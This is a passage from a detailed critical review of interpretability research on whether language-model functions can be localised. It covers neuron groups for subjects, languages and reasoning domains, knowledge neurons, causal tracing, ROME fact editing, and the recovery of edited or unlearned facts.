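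To test for separability, Armstrong and colleagues zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest shares for each subject and compared the damage with that from zeroing a random group. Depending on the model, removing a subject's own group lowered accuracy on that subject by 0.121 to 0.181 "accuracy points" more than removing random neurons did, while the average loss on other subjects was 0.031 to 0.076. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, as seems likely, these are losses of 12 to 18 and 3 to 8 percentage points. These averages suggest that the damage matrices are not flat, although Armstrong and colleagues describe them that way.

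The paper also reports that the ratio of own-subject to other-subject damage never exceeded 2.4. This is inconsistent with the averages, because the model with the lowest loss on other subjects must have a ratio of at least 0.121/0.031, or 3.9. Either way, the evidence points to weak separability rather than none. Separation failed most clearly for elementary science, where removing the subject's group damaged performance on every subject.

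### The same method applied to languages and code

The results were very different when the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and Python code. The table again shows damage in nats, minus the random group's effect. The last column shows the effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written in English.

| Model | Neurons with a share above 60% | Average damage to own domain | Average damage to other domains | GSM8K points lost without code neurons |
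|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.14% | 1.82 | −0.012 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65% | 2.19 | −0.060 | 24.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84% | 3.37 | 0.006 | 16.0 |

An increase of 1.82 nats means the typical probability of the correct next token falls to about a sixth of what it was. The other three domains were almost undamaged, so the separation is very clear within this set of tests.

This success depends little on the 60% threshold. Each of the four groups again contained 2% of the neurons, about 8% in total, so more than 85% of their members must have had a share below 60%. Finding no neurons above that threshold for academic subjects therefore doesn't rule out groups that matter.

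Armstrong and colleagues also point out that the groups for different languages hardly overlap. Any two shared at most 0.3% of their combined neurons, but most pairs of subject groups shared less than 0.2%. Two random groups of this size would share about 1%. The method would produce nearly disjoint groups whatever the neurons did, because a neuron's shares have to add up to 100%, so a neuron with a high share for Chinese can't also have a high share for Spanish.

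How specific a group of neurons looks in a damage matrix depends on which tasks the matrix includes. The code group looked specific to code until the experimenters added GSM8K, which showed that it also mattered for mathematics. In all three models, removing the code neurons hurt performance on GSM8K more than removing the English neurons did, even though the problems are in English. The code group may contain neurons that calculate, or just neurons that handle digits and symbols, which are common in both code and worked solutions.

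Removing the Chinese neurons lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 10 points and Qwen's by 1.3, and left Mistral's unchanged. The paper attributes this to how much Chinese mathematics each model presumably saw in training, but that would suggest the largest loss in Qwen, which comes from a Chinese company. Llama's 10-point difference is also only about two standard errors, with 150 problems and one random group.

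The claim that larger models have stronger language groups is no better supported. It rests on three models from three families, which differ in training data as well as size. Much of the apparent trend comes from the Chinese group in Mistral-7B, with damage of 8.58 nats. The other three groups in Mistral average 1.63 nats, less than the average for all four groups in the smallest model.

According to the paper's introduction, removing 2% of the neurons does about 94% of the maximum damage, but the average in its results is 72%. The Chinese group in Mistral is close to the 94% figure. Removing 0.5% of the neurons did 6.09 nats of damage, removing 2% did 8.58, and the damage levelled off at about 9.03 with 5%. For languages in general, 72% is the safer figure.

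### Kinds of reasoning

Han and colleagues used 46 tasks in four domains, each of which corresponds to a network of regions in the human brain:

- Language (8 tasks), such as choosing between "stand" and "stands" after "the actresses".
- Formal reasoning (20 tasks), including arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of short programs.
- Physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as whether an iron chain floats or sinks.
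- Social reasoning (9 tasks), such as how someone feels after losing a competition.

Every problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. The researchers used these pairs to compute an attribution score for each feed-forward neuron at the last token before the answer. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons that most supported the correct answer. Across the six models, which had 24 to 123 billion parameters, each group contained 1,311 to 2,523 neurons.

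Overlap here is the number of neurons in both groups divided by the number in either. It averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. Two groups of 1,311 neurons with 12.9% overlap share about 300, so more than three-quarters of each group is not shared even within a domain. At 3.0%, they share about 76, compared with one or two for random groups. The domains are therefore distinct but not fully separate, and no domain has a single set of neurons that all its tasks use.

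For the causal test, Han and colleagues chose neurons using one task and intervened on them while the model performed another, which is stricter than testing on new examples of the same task. They replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were from different domains. They didn't compare against random groups of neurons, but groups that are important for tasks in other domains are arguably a stricter control.

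The table gives the results by domain, averaged over the six models.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

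Formal reasoning has the most tasks, so it provides 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks within a domain, and it also has the strongest effects. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average loss from 25.9 points to 19.1. Many of the formal tasks are close variants of one another, such as adding two numbers and adding three, and it would be surprising if these didn't share neurons. For social reasoning, the difference in damage was not statistically significant.

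Replacing an activation with its value on the other version is a dose of −1 on the scale introduced earlier, so it also adds evidence for the wrong answer. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the activations with the neurons' averages and, separately, with zeros. Each table cell gives the points lost on other tasks in the same domain, then on tasks in other domains.

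| Domain | Value on the other version | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The domains remain distinct with every method, but the losses within a domain shrink by more than half. Using the neurons to steer the model towards a wrong answer is therefore much more effective than removing them to prevent a right one. A model can do most physical reasoning tasks without the neurons that matter most for another physical task, perhaps because each task has many neurons of its own or because other neurons can take over.

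### Controls for ability and vocabulary

Tasks in the same domain share features unrelated to reasoning. For example, social problems mention people and feelings, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples before the question. Any method that responds to these features might sort the tasks into the right domains.

As a check, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the others. They counted a pair of problems as correct only if the model preferred the right answer to both versions, so guessing would give 25%. GPT-2 got 77% of language pairs right, but only 3% of formal, 5% of physical and 9% of social pairs, mostly because it favoured the same answer to both versions. Overlap within its domains was 2.7 times the overlap between them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without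 the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely significant.

This makes it unlikely that the prompts alone create the pattern. But GPT-2 differs from the other models in much more than its ability to reason. It has only 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so the top 0.1% is about 37, and the overlap between groups this small is noisy. An early checkpoint of one of the large models would have been a closer match.

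They also tested whether similar prompts could explain the overlap. They grouped the tasks by prompt similarity, using four measures ranging from shared words to a model trained to compare sentence meanings. They then used the adjusted Rand index to score how well each grouping matched the four domains. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, compared with 0.39 for the sentence model and 0.12 for shared words.

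Being in the same domain still predicted greater neuron overlap after controlling for any of these measures. The remaining effect was smaller with the sentence model as the control (0.14 standard deviations) than with the others (0.38 to 0.47). Similarity of meaning thus seems to explain only part of the pattern.

The controls cover the prompts but not the answers. Many arithmetic and code problems have numerical answers, and Han and colleagues scored neurons just before the model produced the answer. Some of the shared neurons may therefore help the model choose between numbers without doing any of the calculation.

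### How far the two studies conflict

The most important difference between the studies is what they compare. Questions on different subjects, such as anatomy and history, may both require the model to recall a fact and match it to one of four options. Han and colleagues compared tasks that call for different operations, such as adding numbers and inferring an emotion. A model could have separate neurons for these operations without having separate neurons for biology and law.

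Armstrong and colleagues were also unlikely to find neurons that help to answer a question. They recorded activations on the question text without the answer options, because in a pilot experiment the options had made the activations cluster by the letter the model was about to output. This was sensible if the aim was to find neurons that respond to a subject. But it meant that they selected neurons by their activation while the model processes the question, whereas Han and colleagues selected them by their influence on the answer. This difference probably matters, because activation alone did badly in Shilov and colleagues' causal tests.

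The replacement value can't explain the disagreement, because the domains in Qwen2.5-32B were still distinct when the experimenters used zeros. The number of neurons removed might explain more of it. Armstrong and colleagues removed 2% of the neurons, 20 times the share that Han and colleagues removed for their main results. Han and colleagues also tried other shares. The first two columns of figures below are averages over six models, and the last two are for Qwen2.5-32B, with each domain weighted equally.

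| Share of neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Points lost within domains | Points lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Removing a domain's neurons damages that domain 9 times as much as other domains when the groups contain 0.1% of the neurons, but only 4.7 times as much at 1% and 2.6 times at 5%. At 2%, the ratio would probably be between 2.6 and 4.7. The reported ratio for academic subjects, whether 2.4 or nearer 4, is in or near this range. The measures differ too much for a precise comparison, but Armstrong and colleagues might have found clearer groups for subjects if they had removed fewer neurons.

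Model size probably matters less. The smallest model that Han and colleagues used is more than three times the size of the largest that Armstrong and colleagues used, so separate groups could emerge only in large models. But the domains didn't become more distinct with size between 24 and 123 billion parameters, and Li and Subramani found task-specific neurons in models of 2 to 4 billion parameters.

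So the studies conflict much less than their conclusions suggest. To find out how much conflict remains, someone would have to select neurons for academic subjects by attribution, with paired questions, in the same models and at several group sizes.

### What counts as a language group

A group of neurons for language in general, as opposed to French or Chinese, is harder to define than a group for arithmetic. Every task a language model performs involves language, so removing all the neurons required for reading would also destroy the model's ability to reason.

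In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to locate the brain's language areas, which compares responses to sentences with responses to strings of made-up words. They applied it to the vectors that each transformer block passes to the next, so their units are single entries in those vectors rather than feed-forward neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 such units. They selected the units that responded most reliably to sentences, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words.

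In ten models, zeroing a selected 0.125% of the units clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests, while zeroing random units had little effect. When the researchers zeroed 1% of the units, Llama continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of". They acknowledge that a model in this state can't do any task given in words. The result therefore shows that these units are necessary for language, but it can't show that language is separable from reasoning.

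Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt even the evidence that the selected units are necessary. They note that a few units in each layer can have activations up to 20 times larger than the others, and that even rounding their values too coarsely can ruin a model. A search for large differences in activation may select these units, and zeroing them would then badly damage the model whether or not they had anything to do with language.

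This is a serious concern, although the selection method partly guards against it. The method ranks units by a t-statistic, which divides the difference between the two averages by a measure of how much the activations vary. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 doesn't change this statistic, so large activations alone aren't enough to get a unit selected. Repeating the ablation but leaving out the units with the largest activations would show whether the concern is justified.

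The language neurons that Han and colleagues found are a much narrower group. Both versions of each problem are nearly identical English sentences, so neurons needed to read English at all should have similar activations on both and receive low scores. Five of the eight language tasks concern agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject. Han and colleagues therefore separated reasoning mostly from the choice of grammatical forms, which a model does not need to get sums right. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models and likewise found that several kinds of agreement share units.

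AlKhamissi and colleagues had less success with reasoning. They looked for units for demanding tasks by comparing activations on hard and easy arithmetic problems, and for units for understanding other people's beliefs by comparing ten stories about mistaken beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or signs. Zeroing the units selected for demanding tasks did more damage than zeroing random units in only three of ten models, and zeroing those selected for beliefs did so in only four. The size of the models, at most 13 billion parameters, may explain these results, but the method may matter as much. Hard and easy sums use many of the same operations, so comparing them could miss the neurons that do the arithmetic.

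Hanna and colleagues looked for a broader division between getting the form of language right and using language to do something else. They chose five formal tasks, such as agreement and naming the category that roses belong to, and five functional ones, such as recalling a capital city and keeping track of which object is in which box. In five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, they found a circuit for each task, meaning a set of connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. They accepted a circuit only if it preserved at least 85% of the model's performance on the task when all other connections carried signals from an altered prompt.

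The overlap between circuits showed no sign of a common language group. The median overlap was 15% between two formal tasks, 11% between two functional tasks and 11% between one of each. But when the researchers used one task's circuit to perform another, both formal and functional circuits did better on other tasks of their own kind.

The two results can both be true because overlap counts every connection equally. If two circuits of 100 connections share only ten, but those ten account for most of each circuit's performance, each circuit may perform the other's task well. For the same reason, the low overlap between neuron groups in different domains isn't sufficient evidence of separability without the ablations. The study also treats whole layers as units, so its circuits can't distinguish two groups of neurons within the same layer.

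### Whether the training data drew the boundaries

Armstrong and colleagues explain their results by arguing that groups form only where the training data was already divided by token. Chinese and English use mostly different tokens, so training on Chinese changes one set of parameters and leaves those for English largely unchanged. Biology and physics questions in English use mostly the same tokens, so training on either subject changes the same parameters.

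The gradient for a neuron's output vector shows how this could work. If $h_i$ is the neuron's activation, $v_i$ its output vector and $y$ the output of the layer, then for a single token

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i}=h_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}$$

A token that barely activates a neuron therefore has little effect on the neuron's output vector during training. If a neuron happens to respond more to Chinese than to English early in training, Chinese text will have more influence on its output vector, and the neuron could become more specialised over time. The equation doesn't refer to tokens themselves, so the same process could also separate addition from social reasoning if they activate different neurons, even when both tasks are in plain English.

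Some of the evidence on languages supports the explanation. Verma and colleagues found that most of the neurons LAPE selects for Hindi change when only the script changes. The contrast between languages and academic subjects also fits, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because languages differ in grammar and sound as well as in tokens. Armstrong and colleagues didn't train any models on altered data, but one could test the explanation by giving every word a second token and using the second set in half of the training documents. If different tokens are enough to create groups, the model should develop separate neurons for the two halves, even though their language and subjects are the same.

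Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested whether groups can form along other lines. They separated the content of a problem from the operation that the model has to perform on it:

| Task | Example of input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate in digits | 2 * 1 + 3 | 5 |
| Calculate in words | two times one plus three | five |
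| Convert digits to words | 2 * 1 + 3 | two times one plus three |
| Convert words to digits | two times one plus three | 2 * 1 + 3 |

In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for the two calculation tasks overlapped relatively strongly, as did those for the two conversion tasks. Calculation and conversion circuits were less alike. If tokens determined the circuits, calculating in digits should resemble converting digits to words, since both start from the same expression. The results also weaken the objection that arithmetic tasks share neurons only because their answers are numbers, since one calculation task has answers in digits and the other in words.

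Kisako and colleagues found a similar gap between arithmetic and grammar in all five of their models. One task was to find the part of an arithmetic expression to calculate first, and another was to find the main word of a sentence's innermost phrase. Although these two tasks were designed to be as alike as possible, the circuit for each performed poorly on the other.

The division between calculation and conversion was not complete. When circuits were made up of the top 2.5% of connections, Llama's circuit for converting digits to words also did the calculations reasonably well. The researchers suspect that this circuit included connections that conversion doesn't need. In Qwen3-8B, the two kinds of task separated more clearly when each circuit was only as large as its task required. The main results also depend on only the first token of each answer. When converting digits to words, this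 token is the name of the first number, which is much easier to produce than the whole expression. Like Hanna and colleagues, the researchers treated each feed-forward layer as a single unit, so their results don't identify groups of neurons.

Even so, groups do not seem to form only where tokens differ. Han and colleagues included arithmetic in both digits and words in their formal domain, and report that the same neurons serve arithmetic problems in different formats. A difference in tokens probably makes groups easier to detect by average activation. Attribution can also find groups that correspond to the operation, although these are less sharply separated than the groups for languages.

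## Locating facts in particular layers

The narrowest function researchers have tried to locate in a dense model is knowledge of a single fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. One line of work assigns each fact to about four neurons, and another assigns it to a band of layers. If a fact were stored separately in either way, an engineer could delete or correct it without affecting the rest of the model's knowledge. Both approaches start from the same interpretation of the feed-forward layer.

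### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpret a feed-forward layer's sum over neurons as a memory lookup. Each neuron's input vector is a key that matches certain texts, and its output vector is the value the layer retrieves when the key matches. This interpretation doesn't change the equation, so it is useful only if the keys and values in trained models have recognisable content.

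Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia and collected the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most. Graduate students found at least one pattern in every neuron's passages. These were mostly surface patterns in the lower layers, such as passages that end in "substitutes", and mostly topics in the upper layers, such as television shows. The researchers also converted each neuron's output vector into a ranking of possible next tokens. In the upper layers, the top token matched the token that followed the passage that most activated the neuron up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. In the lower ten layers, the two almost never matched.

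These patterns are mostly not facts, and the 25 passages that activate a neuron most strongly may not be typical of what it responds to. Neurons also act in combination. A typical text activated 10% to 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its neurons. The memory interpretation therefore fits whole layers better than single neurons. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains recall with a single weight that links a "Golden Gate Bridge" neuron to an "in San Francisco" neuron, but adds that features rarely correspond to single neurons in practice.

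### Four neurons for a fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons of individual facts in BERT-base, which fills in blanks. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Write several prompts that express the fact in different words, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".
2. On each prompt, score every feed-forward neuron at the position of the blank.
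3. Keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score on that prompt.
4. Of these, keep the neurons that most of the prompts have in common. The required share starts at 70%.

The score uses integrated gradients. If $\bar h_i$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(\alpha\bar h_i)$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has only a fraction $\alpha$ of that activation, the score is

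$$\bar h_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar h_i)}{\partial h_i}\,d\alpha = P(\bar h_i)-P(0)$$

The right-hand side follows because the formula changes only one neuron at a time. The score is therefore how much zeroing that neuron alone would lower the answer's probability. Like single-neuron ablation, it would miss both neurons in the earlier capped-sum example.

Across 27,738 facts, the procedure found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 neurons, while two facts of different types shared 0.09. Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen by activation alone had almost no effect.

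Dai and colleagues adjusted the share in step 4 until the average number of neurons was between two and five, which largely explains the figure of four. The 29% drop is relative, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43, and the right answer may well still rank first. Some drop was also to be expected, because the score selects neurons by how much probability the answer loses without them.

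Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search in BERT on grammar instead of facts. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" either agrees with its noun or doesn't. The same neuron turned up for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and another for most combinations with "this" or "that". Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely, but also "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but usually precedes a plural one. So the method can find neurons that favour certain words even when no fact is involved. But zeroing these neurons reversed the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases.

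*Darkness Visible* (2026) goes further and argues that knowledge neurons don't store facts. It repeats the attribution for 20 prompts in one layer of 3,072 neurons and takes the top 20 neurons for each. Eight neurons appeared in the lists of at least 16 prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Zeroing a prompt's top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. By the formula above, a neuron with a high score should support the answer when it acts alone, so either the 20 neurons interact or the replication computed the score differently. The test is small and doesn't show what would happen in BERT, where facts of different types shared hardly any neurons. But step 4 can't exclude neurons that are influential on every prompt, because they pass it for every fact.

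### Tracing a fact through the network

Dai and colleagues searched only at the blank, where the model predicts the answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which searches every token position and layer. The example below is from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which applied the method to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

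1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The experimenters save the hidden states, which are the vectors for each token after each block.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's four tokens ("The", "Space", "Need" and "le") before the first block. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
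3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved state, such as the one for "le" after block 10, and let the rest of the network continue from there.

Suppose the third run raises the probability to 0.60 (an invented figure). The restored state's indirect effect is then 0.60 − 0.001 = 0.599, or 65% of the probability lost to the noise. Repeating the third step for every token and layer maps where restoring a clean state can recover the answer.

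Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, in layer 15, raised it by 8.7 points. They also restored feed-forward and attention outputs separately, ten consecutive layers at a time because restoring a single layer's output had a negligible effect. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs by up to 1.6. At the prompt's last token, restoring attention outputs in the layers around layer 32 raised it by about 8 points.

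They concluded that middle feed-forward layers retrieve stored information about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt. Maps for GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX looked similar.

### Where a fact passes and where it is kept

A hidden state is the running sum of what earlier blocks have written, so a large effect from restoring it doesn't mean that the block just before it holds the fact. Suppose the feed-forward layer in block 6 adds "Seattle" to the vector for "le", and blocks 7 to 15 add nothing relevant. Restoring the state after block 12 will still recover the answer, even though the weights that produce it are in block 6 and block 12 has contributed nothing.

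Meng and colleagues helped distinguish the two by restoring a hidden state as before while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Apparently, the low-layer states identify the subject, and the middle feed-forward layers then add the facts about it. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead made no comparable difference.

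This is better evidence of retrieval than the maps alone, but it is an average over facts and points to a range of layers, each with thousands of neurons. Tracing also tests whether restoring a state is enough to recover the fact in a corrupted run. It doesn't show that the intact model needs a particular layer for the fact, and self-repair could compensate if that layer were removed.

### Rewriting a fact

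Meng and colleagues then tried to confirm the location by editing it. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the matrix $W$ of a layer's output vectors as a memory in which $Wk$ is the value stored under the key $k$. Here the key is the list of all the layer's activations at the subject's last token, so it doesn't correspond to any one neuron. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they average this list over several texts to get $k_*$ and search for a layer output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". They then change the matrix to

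$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

where $C$ records which activations tend to occur together in Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat Wk_*=v_*$, so the layer now returns the new value for the Space Needle. The factor $C^{-1}$ keeps the change small for keys that are common in ordinary text.

The table gives results for 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the model preferred the new answer to the true one. The third shows how often it still preferred the true answer on prompts about similar subjects.

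| Method | Edited prompt | Same fact in other words | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Edits carried over best to other wordings when they were made around layer 18, close to where feed-forward layers had the largest effect in tracing. Meng and colleagues took this match as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

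For individual facts, tracing results don't predict which layers are best to edit. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found many whose tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where editing methods usually intervene. They also edited each fact at several layers. In most layers, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was near zero, and in layer 6, ROME's default for this model, it was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

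Those two percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% may reflect failures at the last layer. But they repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and different goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more variance for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

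An edit can succeed in a layer far from where the original fact is stored because all layers write to the same running sum. If layers 5 to 8 together add 4 to the score of "Seattle" and an edit makes layer 20 add 6 to the score of "Paris", the model will answer "Paris" even though the weights that produce "Seattle" are unchanged. ROME also searches for a layer output that produces the new answer, so its success shows that the layer can control the answer, but not that it stored the old one.

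Defenders of localisation can still argue that facts are tied to a type of component and a position in the text. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to reveal the role of feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still counts the probing and editing studies as strong evidence that feed-forward layers store facts, although the editing studies are open to the objection above.

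Different methods can agree on which layers matter for recalling facts and still be a poor guide to which layers to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In both models, the ranking of layers by causal tracing closely matched the rankings by gradient attribution and ablation, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. The correlation between tracing and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers.

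### The same fact in other words

If a group of neurons stores a fact, those neurons should matter however the question is worded. Dai and colleagues built this into their search by keeping neurons that different wordings shared. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) instead found the neurons for each wording separately and measured how much the sets overlapped. Their consistency score is the number of neurons that appear for more than one wording, divided by the number that appear for at least one. If three wordings give the sets {A, B}, {B, C} and {D, E}, only B appears more than once, so the score is 1/5.

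They tested GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with three methods of finding the neurons. All three methods classified 42% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 and 77% in Llama 3. These percentages depend on the cutoff, but the scores are low throughout. With Dai and colleagues' attribution method in Llama 3, inconsistent facts averaged 0.03 and consistent ones only 0.16.

Some of this could be noise in the attribution, since Li and Subramani found that two refined methods mostly select different neurons for the same task. Chen and colleagues therefore also erased facts by zeroing the weights of the selected neurons. In these Llama 3 results, higher scores in the first two columns mean more successful erasure, and higher scores in the third mean less damage to unrelated questions.

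| Facts and neurons erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, one wording's neurons | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent, one wording's neurons | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent, all wordings' neurons | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent, all wordings' neurons | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one wording worked about as well on that wording as it did for consistent facts, but hardly at all on the other wordings. If the neuron selection were mostly noise, erasure should have failed on the original wording too. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings affected the other wordings, but it more than doubled perplexity and damaged unrelated knowledge. Chen and colleagues conclude that such neurons are specific to the question rather than the fact, and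 that attention helps select which of them respond.

ROME's edits have a similar weakness. After Niu and colleagues changed GPT-2 XL's answer to "To treat my toothache, I should see a" from "dentist" to "lawyer", the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After they changed the capital of Canada to Rome, it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". The first failure is more serious, because the second may only show that the model stores a fact and its reverse separately. Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME treats the two as separate associations.

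The layers where a piece of knowledge is located can also depend on how the prompt expresses it. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces general rules in Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. The effects peaked in earlier layers for a rule's formula and its description in words, and in middle layers for specific instances of the rule.

### Facts that come back

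Another way to test whether a fact was stored where an editor changed the model is to try to recover it after the edit. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) tries to recover original facts from edited models through the prompt, without changing the weights. Across three models and five editing techniques, a learned prompt made of continuous vectors recovered 80% of held-out facts, and an ordinary text prompt recovered 49%. Because these facts were held out, the learned prompt is unlikely to have supplied the answers itself. So in most cases the edit had hidden the old fact without removing it, as in the example with Seattle and Paris.

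Methods for making a model forget have the same problem, whether or not they target particular layers. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) finds that supposedly forgotten facts are often easier to recover through multi-step reasoning questions than through direct ones. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), training on unrelated material revived an erased concept. The weights moved back along the direction in which erasure had shifted them, which random drift is unlikely to explain.

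*Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) reports that erasing other facts can begin to restore a previously erased one. In Qwen2-0.5B, erasing a fact about the Eiffel Tower raised its negative log-likelihood from 0.05 to 8.91 nats, and two later erasures of other concepts brought it down to 4.85. The probability of the answer thus fell from 95% to about 0.01%, then rose to 0.8%, so the model was still very unlikely to give it. Still, the result shows that the weights involved in one fact also affect others.

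### Candidates in current models

Causal tracing still finds peaks in newer models, but not at the same depth. According to *Moir* (2026), the effect in Llama-3.1-8B is largest at layer 4 of 32, much earlier than in GPT-2 XL. The effect is most concentrated in Qwen3 and most spread out in OLMo2. Even so, *Moir* warns that the weights in these layers don't store facts in isolation. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) argues even more strongly against a single location.

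*Look Before You Leap* (2026) comes closer to a test of separability for layers. It ablates spans of neighbouring layers and compares the effect on factual words with the effect on function words such as "of" and "the". Ablating feed-forward layers gave the largest difference. Ablating attention also gave a noticeable difference, but ablating both together did not increase it further. This suggests that some spans matter more for facts than for grammar. But function words are often easy to guess from the surrounding words, so almost any ablation might affect them less. Each span is also used for many facts, so it can't be a separate store for any one of them.

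The best recent evidence that knowledge can be located in individual neurons concerns people and things rather than individual facts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looks for "entity cells", feed-forward neurons that respond consistently to prompts about one entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, reversing the sign of such a neuron's activation made the model much worse at recalling facts about that entity, but it still wrote fluently and knew almost as much about other entities as before. Activating a single neuron often made the model recall facts about the entity. The neurons also responded to aliases, misspellings and names in other languages, so they don't depend on wording in the way Chen and colleagues found for many facts.

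Reversing the sign of a cell's activation does more than remove its signal, however. If a cell has an activation of 4 on its own entity and 0 on others, setting it to 0 would already make the entity look absent, and setting it to −4 doubles the change. The amnesia may therefore come partly from a signal the model never normally receives. The results were also weaker and less consistent in the other models tested.

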